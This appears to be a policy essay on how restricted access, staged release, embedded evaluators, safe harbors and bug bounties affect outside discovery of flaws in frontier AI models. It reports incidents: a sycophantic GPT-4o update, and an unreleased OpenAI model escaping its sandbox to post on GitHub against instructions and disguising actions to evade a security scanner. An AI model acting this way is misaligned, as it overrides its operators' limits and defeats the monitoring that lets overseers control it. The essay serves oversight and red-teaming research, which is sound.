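OpenAI is closing this route. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used its self-serve fine-tuning have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to train new versions from 6 January 2027. After that, an outside team with a new idea of this kind can still try it on open-weight models, but it will need OpenAI's cooperation to test whether the result holds for OpenAI's models.

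## What goes unseen when only insiders and chosen testers have the model?

People without access to the model can't fine-tune it or examine its word probabilities. If planned tests by the developer's staff and chosen testers miss a flaw before release, it stays hidden until the model reaches the public or an insider comes across it while using the model. OpenAI has had a prominent case of each.

### Two flaws that testing missed

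On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT far more sycophantic. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI reported on 2 May that the update had done well in automated evaluations and that users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. Users noticed within days. By 27 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly acknowledged the problem, and the company began withdrawing the update the next day.

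Restricted access can't explain much of this, because the flaw was visible in ordinary conversation and people working with OpenAI had partly noticed it. An outside tester with a preview and the right to publish might have warned the public slightly earlier, but the main failure was that OpenAI trusted its numbers over its testers. The trial with real users made this worse, because people tend to like flattery and their approval counted in the update's favour.

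The second case involves an unreleased model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described what else the model had done during limited internal use.

In one test, OpenAI had the model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to share its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to get private solutions that other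 systems had submitted, and disguised its actions to get past a security scanner. Earlier models had usually stopped at such barriers, and OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such failures.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of checking each one separately. It then restored limited access several weeks before telling the public.

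Outsiders saw part of the first failure without knowing what it was. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was evaluating on the same contest. Readers could see the model's new method, but only OpenAI had the logs showing how the post got there.

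| | GPT-4o update | Long-running model |
|---|---|---|
| Who had it first | Staff, expert testers and a small group of users | OpenAI staff |
| Who found the flaw | Users and OpenAI, within about three days of the rollout | OpenAI, by monitoring internal use |
| When the public learned | The same weekend, April 2025 | 20 July 2026, at least several weeks after the finding |
| What OpenAI did | Withdrew the update | Paused access, added safeguards, restored limited access |

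Nobody can calculate a discovery delay for the long-running model, because no outsider found the flaw. The public learned of it only because OpenAI chose to publish.

OpenAI has since made such disclosures more regular. On 16 September 2026, its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track and disclose this kind of behaviour, and came with six reports on what it had observed over the previous six months. This is better than no disclosure, but the public may have waited up to six months to learn of the earliest observation.

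### How long chosen testers get

Chosen testers can examine a model before its release, but usually not for long. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. Some testers have had longer since then, such as the private firms that attacked GPT-5.6. A chosen tester can also inform the public early, as METR (2026) did when it published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's approval, 13 days before the model's release.

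Short testing windows are a particular problem with models that work for a long time. OpenAI describes runs that may last days or even weeks. If a model starts misbehaving only on the sixth day of a task, a tester with five days of access can't see it happen, however many copies run at once. In 28 days, a tester could complete four six-day runs in a row and change the set-up after each.

But an afternoon of testing would have been long enough for the GitHub incident to happen. To find it, an outsider would have needed the unreleased model and a realistic task that gave the model a reason to break out, and more time with a different model would not have helped.

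Outside testers have often had access only to a model's final version, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It also argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. Some outside testers have had earlier access, as when OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of GPT-5, which they tested for deception, hacking ability and other risks.

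Apollo is clearly right about the dates, but that doesn't show that outsiders would have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI's own staff had full access and didn't prevent it. Apollo also has a stake in its recommendation, because it wants to do the work itself. Its argument is stronger about what happens after an incident, when outsiders already inside the company can learn of it without waiting for an announcement.

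### Washington asks for the models first

AISI typically tests models before their public release, but in September 2026 it lost some of that access. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly, citing Politico's sources, writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Kelly asked both companies for confirmation, but neither had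 answered when his article appeared.

The official's account is a little hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before their release. They could both be true if US testers had finished first on those occasions. In that case the policy already existed, and the companies departed from past practice in September by launching before AISI could test.

Under this arrangement, anyone could pay to use the three models from 22 September, while the British government's specialists had to wait for the versions and information that make their tests useful.

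AISI published its study of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated attacks 25 days after the model's release, whereas it had published its jailbreak results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on release day. The 25 days give a rough idea of the possible lag but don't measure it, because AISI may have had Astra well before it published, and a study of behaviour takes a different amount of work from a jailbreak test.

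For Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna, the delay would run from the day AISI would normally have started testing to the day it did start. When reports were written in late September, the end date of the hold was not known. The reports show that a government restricted an outside tester, but not how many days the delay lasted or whether AISI would have found anything that the American testers missed.

A hold of this kind also differs from a developer keeping everyone out, because US officials are outside the companies too and may well find serious flaws. But two institutes with different methods would be more likely to notice a rare flaw than one, so making them take turns loses some time even if the first is very good.

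### What became of "employee-like access"

The Hugging Face break-in put pressure on companies to give outsiders access much earlier. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Evaluators with that access could follow a model through training and internal use instead of waiting for a finished version.

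Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Private talks on the details then covered ways to keep secrets from reaching rivals, according to Reuters, such as having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company considers most valuable can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

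OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time to fix problems before findings are published.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). The terms below come from the assessors' and OpenAI's announcements, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

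| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and training versions, training data, test results, monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
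| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal signals, analysed on Goodfire's platform |

This is far more access than outsiders have usually had. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors have missed. If it finds one, the records should show how long the evidence had been in OpenAI's logs. That would be a rare direct measurement of what insiders overlook.

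Transluce also has less access than an OpenAI employee. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the two levels of access are "not comparable". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Contact with employees is the most disputed point. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having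 a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

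Both descriptions can be accurate. An assessor may see extremely sensitive records about one training run and still not know that a colleague down the corridor is worried about another. Under these terms, someone who already knows what to look for will miss less than someone looking for the unexpected, and both of OpenAI's cases above began with surprises.

Apollo Research has been the most critical of the four. Its original announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), described work across training, evaluations and internal deployment, under "scoped rules of access". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes also reported that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo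 might be unable to reach a definitive result.

This account is brief and second-hand, and the narrow scope might apply only to the first of the two stages OpenAI had always planned for Apollo's work. But in September, before the pilot, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

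Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks OpenAI picked credible assessors and deserves some credit for acting voluntarily, but that the programme plainly falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair, since two of the four assessors themselves describe the terms as limited.

### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask Transluce and Apollo to redact confidential information from their reports, including evidence behind their conclusions. Apollo says that OpenAI may not ask it to redact information merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. Both organisations can say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

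Under another of its terms, which matters more for the timing of discoveries, Transluce may examine an internal-only model but may not publish any results about it. If this rule had covered the long-running model, an outsider who saw it break out of its sandbox could have told OpenAI's safety committee, which will receive Transluce's full findings, but could not have told the public. Embedding can therefore bring the first outside discovery forward by months without changing when everyone else finds out.

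METR accepted similar compromises in an earlier pilot with several companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that it tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions but thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If the report includes dates, it would be some of the best evidence available on whether restricted access delays discovery. For example, if OpenAI declined a request in December and someone found a flaw in the same area in June, it would be fairly clear how long the refusal had delayed the discovery.

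Money could also affect what assessors are willing to write. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Both a paid firm and an unpaid one that hopes for broader access next year have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

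### The dispute over three dismissals

Assessors who rely on employees for information need those employees to feel free to talk. On 1 October 2026, between Altman's pledge and the start of the pilot, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

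The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the three had done. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports the same explanation.

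Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. According to the researchers' joint letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

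The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. An employee with a duty to speak to an investigator can still break company policy by what they share, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. Deciding between these accounts would require the messages, OpenAI's policy at the time, and examples of how it had treated similar cases.

The dismissals did not delay METR's account of the break-in, which had already appeared in late August, but they could affect later work. The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about their departure had chilled a culture of speaking freely about safety. If they are right, an employee who notices something strange in a training run might now wait for formal approval before mentioning it to an assessor, or say nothing. However, the researchers are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a case in which an employee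 held back a finding.

### Staged release

Many developers release a model in stages, first to some of their staff, then to a few trusted partners and finally to everyone. OpenAI uses the long-running model to argue for this approach. It says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a company should start with limited, closely monitored use that it can pause. Companies also have security reasons to limit who can use an unreleased model.

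The argument works well for flaws that turn up fairly often. In an invented example, staff run 5,000 sessions a day for 60 days, a flaw causes an incident once in 100,000 sessions, and someone always recognises the incident. The staff would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident, and could pause the model after the first. If the company had instead released the model immediately to users running ten million sessions a day, those users would have suffered about 100 incidents on the first day.

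If the flaw were a hundred times rarer, appearing once in ten million sessions, the staff would have only a 3% chance of seeing it in their 60 days. The public would see it about once a day from the day of release. Staging would delay both the harm and its independent discovery by 60 days, but would prevent almost none of the harm. The company could use the time to build better safeguards, which may help a good deal, but it probably wouldn't know about this flaw.

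Real staff are not a random sample of the public. They set models harder tasks and understand the results better, which would have helped with the long-running model. But they are less likely to use a chatbot for comfort or flattery, so they are badly placed to find a flaw like GPT-4o's. Even the trial with real users, which was meant to catch problems, gave misleading results because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers.

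Staging also prevents outsiders from checking the fix. OpenAI tested its new safeguards on the long-running model by replaying a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It acknowledges that the model doesn't always try the same thing again in a replay. OpenAI had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access, but everyone who judged the severity and looked for evasions worked for OpenAI, which wanted to use the model.

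A company could keep most of the safety benefit and still let independent discovery start earlier. It would need to admit assessors at the first stage, under the same monitoring as its staff, and let them publish what they find about internal-only models after it has had a set period to fix the problem. OpenAI's pilot partly provides this access, but under Transluce's terms, publishing findings about internal-only models has to wait.

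## What do safe harbors promise, and have they worked?

Embedded assessment helps only the few organisations a developer has picked. A safe harbor could protect other outside researchers too. It is a company's public promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith and follow set rules. In a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue them, and in a technical one, it promises not to suspend their accounts. Several AI companies already had legal safe harbors by early 2024, but mainly for people who reported traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. That March, Longpre and colleagues asked the companies to offer both kinds and to extend them to research on how the models behave.

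### The 2024 proposal

The legal promise had four parts. The company would not sue researchers under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting around its technical protections, and it would treat their work as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would waive any of its terms that banned the research, but only for that research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

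Under the technical promise, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. It also could not restrict research merely because the results might harm its interests.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service, harm its users or deliberately look at other people's data. Anyone who came across such data by accident would have to stop, report it immediately and delete all copies.

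According to Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over this, so either could have withdrawn protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked. Under the proposal, researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

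Recovering a suspended account through the courts would take far too long, so the proposal included two other routes. One was prior review by a trusted body, such as a university or a non-profit. The body would approve researchers, give them access through its own API keys (the codes that identify a customer's requests), and be responsible for any misuse of those keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The main risk is that a company might accept only a few partners and leave out its critics. A partner responsible for misuse may also turn down the riskiest tests, which could be the most valuable.

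The other route was an appeal after a suspension, with published criteria, a deadline for the company's answer and, ideally, an independent reviewer. An appeal process delays only suspended researchers, who can't continue testing until they win.

### What a company cannot promise

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who go beyond the access they were given as well as to those who had none. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. A company can give up its right to sue under either law, but it can't decide whom the government prosecutes.

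Many violations of the first law are also crimes, as are wilful violations of section 1201 for commercial gain. Knowingly making a model produce certain content, particularly sexual images of children, can also be illegal in some places, even for red teaming. A company's written promise would probably still help a researcher accused of unauthorized access, since the company would have authorized the work, but it wouldn't help with images that nobody may lawfully produce.

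The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers may not protect everyone who tests AI. Its definition covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a model that lies about finishing a task may have neither. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, had asked the department for clearer guidance on AI. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The department could also change its policy, so Longpre and colleagues think guaranteed protection may require a new statute.

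### The Copyright Office says no

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some activities from section 1201 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. Good-faith security research already had an exemption, and in 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned to exempt research on bias in generative AI as well. HackerOne, an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council, and academics, including several who wrote the 2024 proposal, asked for a broader exemption that also covered research on other harmful outputs. The government refused to add an exemption for this research in October 2024.

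The reasons for the refusal were good news for researchers, because the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concluded that the law probably didn't apply to their research. Someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with a valid password, so they haven't bypassed the login system. A rate limit only makes people wait, and a script that slows down to stay under the limit is complying with it. The office had no evidence that a company's systems process a jailbreak prompt any differently from other prompts. A company may still punish all of these things under its terms of service, as a matter of contract.

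Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fairly called the result *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The office also worried that granting an exemption might imply that similar research without one was illegal.

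Supporters of the exemption had also failed to show that section 1201 stopped anyone. They described a general fear of the law but gave no example of a study that somebody had abandoned because of it. The U.S. Copyright Office quoted against them the 2024 proposal's statement that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. If the office is right, a promise not to suspend accounts is worth considerably more than a promise not to sue under section 1201, which removes a small risk.

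The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the office must consult, disagreed and supported an exemption. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden standing instructions would violate section 1201, and it gave more weight to researchers' statements that the law deterred them. A court could side with either agency, and the decision doesn't affect the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

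Copying the exemption for software security would not have solved the problem, because it covers only devices the researcher has lawfully acquired or systems whose owner has agreed to the test. A security researcher can buy a router and test it, but a closed AI model runs on the developer's machines, and the developer may not agree. The office had "significant reservations" about letting people circumvent controls on servers they have no legal right to use, partly because of the risk of abuse and the cost of the computing.

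Petitions for the next round of exemptions closed in August 2026, and the first comments on proposed new exemptions are due on 7 December, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027.

### What the AI companies have adopted

OpenAI was the first company to act, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but thought it was still unclear which activities qualified. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

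OpenAI's rules are still hard to reconcile. Its policy on public identifiers for software flaws excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour, which OpenAI wants people to report through separate channels. In March 2026 the company opened a bug bounty for some safety problems that aren't security flaws, yet its usage policies ban "unsolicited safety testing".

Anthropic wrote its disclosure policy with conventional security research in mind. As CyberScoop reported in January 2026, the policy defines good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and Anthropic expects researchers to do no more than they need to prove that the vulnerability exists. These terms suit a researcher who has found a security flaw in a website but are a poor fit for one who needs thousands of conversations to measure how often a model deceives its users.

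In late 2026, the companies' usage policies still required their permission to test safeguards. A separate disclosure policy could waive that requirement, which was the aim of the 2024 proposal, but the waiver would have to be clear enough for researchers to rely on.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and offer legal safe harbors, and shared arrangements for passing reports to every company affected. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. It might also help people recognise what they have found. If everyone who saw ChatGPT's strange output in 2023 had reported it to the same body, that body might have recognised the training data sooner.

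### Two newer promises

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched a ready-made safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt for their own systems (HackerOne, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a different promise. The table compares both with the 2024 proposal, using the wording in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

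| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's terms | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Anyone who follows the rules | Anyone who tests an adopting company's own AI in good faith and reports to that company | Outside evaluators the company has selected |
| What they may test | Any behaviour the usage policy forbids | Any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" | Large-scale risks from the most advanced models |
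| Legal protection | No lawsuits | No lawsuits, and no reporting of the researcher | No legal retaliation |
| Account protection | Reasonable efforts not to suspend; appeals | Limited exemption from the terms of service | No technical retaliation |
| Wait before publishing | Usually 90 days | None stated | Normally no more than 30 business days |

HackerOne's definition is broad enough to include deception, bias and dangerous capabilities. The promise not to report researchers reduces their risk of prosecution in practice, since prosecutors may never hear of a test that the company doesn't mention. But the statement provides no appeals process and no independent judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Read literally, it protects only research reported to the company, so a person who tried 500 jailbreaks, found nothing and told nobody might not qualify.

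This promise is also limited to systems the company owns or controls. If a bank adopts the terms for a chatbot built on Claude, it can authorize tests of its own service but not of Anthropic's underlying model. HackerOne's announcement names no company that had adopted the terms. It lists Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer.

The EU code offers better access than either American text. Companies that sign it agree to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version they sell, including its written-out reasoning. Evaluators also get the version with the fewest safeguards. This is close to the model access in the lowest level defined by Charnock and colleagues. A company doesn't have to provide this access if it shows that its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already met the code's standards.

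Each company chooses its own evaluators, though it must publish its selection criteria. The ban on retaliation protects only those evaluators, so it doesn't cover other researchers who have paid accounts. To be protected, evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone.

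The 30-business-day limit on blocking publication could bring findings to the public noticeably sooner. Nasr's team reported a ChatGPT flaw in August 2023. Under the limit, the team could have published around 11 October, seven weeks earlier than it did, although OpenAI would have had less time to fix the flaw. A company can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

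The code is voluntary. Its safety chapter was meant for only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement by the chairs who led the drafting, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. By January 2026, xAI had signed only that chapter and Meta had declined to sign the code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Could attackers claim protection?

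One objection to safe harbors is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Someone caught seeking help with a biological weapon could say they were testing the safeguards, and the company would have promised not to punish them.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people do rather than on who they say they are. Someone who kept a working jailbreak secret, sold it or used it against others would break the rules and lose the protection. Companies could still sue them and prosecutors could still charge them. Because the judgement comes afterwards, it can be based on the person's whole conduct.

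This is a good answer for the legal promise. Criminals rarely tell the company what they find, so very few could meet the conditions, and any who did would have given the company useful information.

Judging good faith afterwards works less well for the technical promise not to block researchers' accounts. A company has to decide whether to block an account while the person is still using it, before it can know what they will do with the answers. If the model gives out dangerous instructions, a later finding of bad faith can't undo that. The authors recognise that telling researchers from attackers is the hard part, and accept that a company may need to review an exemption in advance. Prior review makes most sense for tests that could produce seriously dangerous material. A wrong decision would do much less harm in tests of flattery, bias or memorized novels, so a quick appeal should be enough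 for those.

### Have safe harbors made discovery faster?

HackerOne's executives say that the new terms will help organisations find problems earlier, but the announcement gives no figures for reports or discovery times. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in more testing. It describes its 2022 safe harbor for ordinary software as widely adopted, but adoption doesn't show whether the terms helped anyone find a flaw sooner. Longpre and colleagues likewise argued from experience and didn't measure an effect.

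Evidence submitted to the U.S. Copyright Office includes a comparison from *Masterkey* (2024), which tested jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard and reported no account problems. Repeated failed attempts on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, led to suspension. Partly for this reason, and partly because Ernie was designed for Chinese, the paper left it out of the main study and included only a small experiment on it. A technical safe harbor at Baidu might have allowed a full test, but nobody knows whether that test would have found anything new.

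Other evidence in the same record suggests the benefit could be small. The office listed several studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Bard that researchers had completed without apparent difficulty. Even Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned repeatedly, opened two more accounts and finished his project. But all of these studies were completed, and abandoned ones would be much harder to find.

In theory, safe harbors could greatly speed up the discovery of rare flaws. In the earlier invented example, fear of a ban raised the average wait to 100 days. A safe harbor that brought back half of the missing testers would cut that to about 33 days. It would not help find a flaw that testers can't recognise from a model's outputs.

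OpenAI's decision to widen its policy could serve as a rough natural experiment if its outside reports were compared with those of a company that had no such policy. The comparison is needed because the number of users and testers was growing quickly anyway. Suppose reports to OpenAI rose from 40 a year to 100, while reports to the other company rose from 20 to 45. OpenAI's reports would have grown by a factor of 2.5 and the other company's by a factor of 2.25, so the policy might account for an increase of about 11%, not 150%. To estimate delay, both companies would also have to release the dates when each flaw was first reported and when the flawed model became available.

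## What do bug bounties show about wider testing?

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws within limits the company sets, which gives people a reason to test, while a safe harbor only removes a reason not to. Software companies have run bounties since Netscape started one in 1995, so researchers have a long record of what happens when a company lets many more people look for flaws.

### What the software studies measured

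In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome bounties, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox bounties, or roughly $1,200 and $3,000 each. Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. According to the researchers' comparison, reported by Network Computing, the bounties cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 a day for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day. Outsiders were clearly good value, but these figures can't show when the companies' own staff would have found the same flaws.

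Most people who earned a reward in either programme earned only one. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, offer an explanation based on 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Each researcher brings particular skills and habits, soon uses up the flaws that these can reveal, and moves on to another programme. A company therefore needs a steady supply of new people. Across the 35 programmes, the number of flaws found rose slightly faster than the number of researchers:

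flaws found ∝ (number of researchers)^1.10

By this formula, twice as many researchers find 2.14 times as many flaws, and a programme that lost 80% of its researchers would find 83% fewer flaws. The rate of discovery also fell with time since launch (t), roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, so a typical programme in its tenth week found flaws at about 40% of its first-week rate.

The formula may overstate what extra people achieve. The data come from rewards, so researchers who found nothing probably don't appear in them. Programmes with many easy flaws may also attract more researchers, so the extra researchers may not be why more flaws are found. New programmes also draw some reports away from other companies. In the simplest version of the team's analysis, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one.

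*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* comes closest to measuring delay. In stable releases, the versions most people use, a second person independently reported 8.6% of Chromium's flaws and 9.3% of Firefox's. Nobody else had reported the other nine-tenths by the time the developers fixed them. Without the first finder, the next report of such a flaw would probably have come later than the fix did. Fixes took an average of 81 days in Chromium and 74 in Firefox. Many took only a few days, so the minimum delay was often short, but the study also found that flaws not discovered early can stay hidden for a long time.

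More staff would not fully make up for the missing outsiders, because staff and outsiders reported significantly different types of flaws. Outsiders' reports were also an imperfect guide to the flaws attackers use. The researchers knew of 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. Of those with a severity rating, 62.5% were critical, compared with 25.8% of outsiders' reports.

Nobody knows whether AI flaws are as hard to rediscover as browser flaws. Several people came across ChatGPT's leak of training data within weeks of one another in 2023, so at least some AI flaws seem to be easier to rediscover.

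### Which AI companies accept reports?

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) used lists from the market research firm Gartner to collect the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Their headline percentages have very different denominators.

| Finding | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| No channel for reporting flaws | 96 (36%) | 264 companies |
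| Policy mentions AI risks | 48 (18%) | 264 companies |
| Theft of a model by querying it is in scope | 9 (90%) | 10 mentions |
| Harmful output is in scope | 10 (45%) | 22 mentions |
| Jailbreaks are in scope | 3 (27%) | 11 mentions |
| Hallucination is in scope | 1 (14%) | 7 mentions |

The 27% for jailbreaks therefore represents three of 11 companies, and one more acceptance would have raised it to 36%. Three is about 1% of all 264 companies, but that figure would also be misleading because most of the others have no stated position. The paper also gives 42% for harmful output in one place, though its counts work out to 45%.

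Companies that build models matter most for dangerous capabilities, and only 8% of them had no reporting channel, compared with 36% of companies overall and 68% of data science and machine learning platforms. Of the model builders, 48% mentioned AI flaws or products. The overall figure is therefore a poor description of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Companies were most willing to accept flaws that threatened their own property or their customers' data. Unauthorised data access was in scope all nine times it was mentioned. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to eliminate. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are a poor fit for bounties because it can't fix them one at a time. Both arguments make some sense for a company deciding what to pay for, but a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon affects far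 more than that person's session. In March 2026, OpenAI changed its position somewhat by opening a bounty for safety problems.

### Did the policies come late?

Piao and colleagues used archived web pages to date 205 AI-related changes to company policies between 2018 and 2025. They compared these dates with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and with academic papers on AI security.

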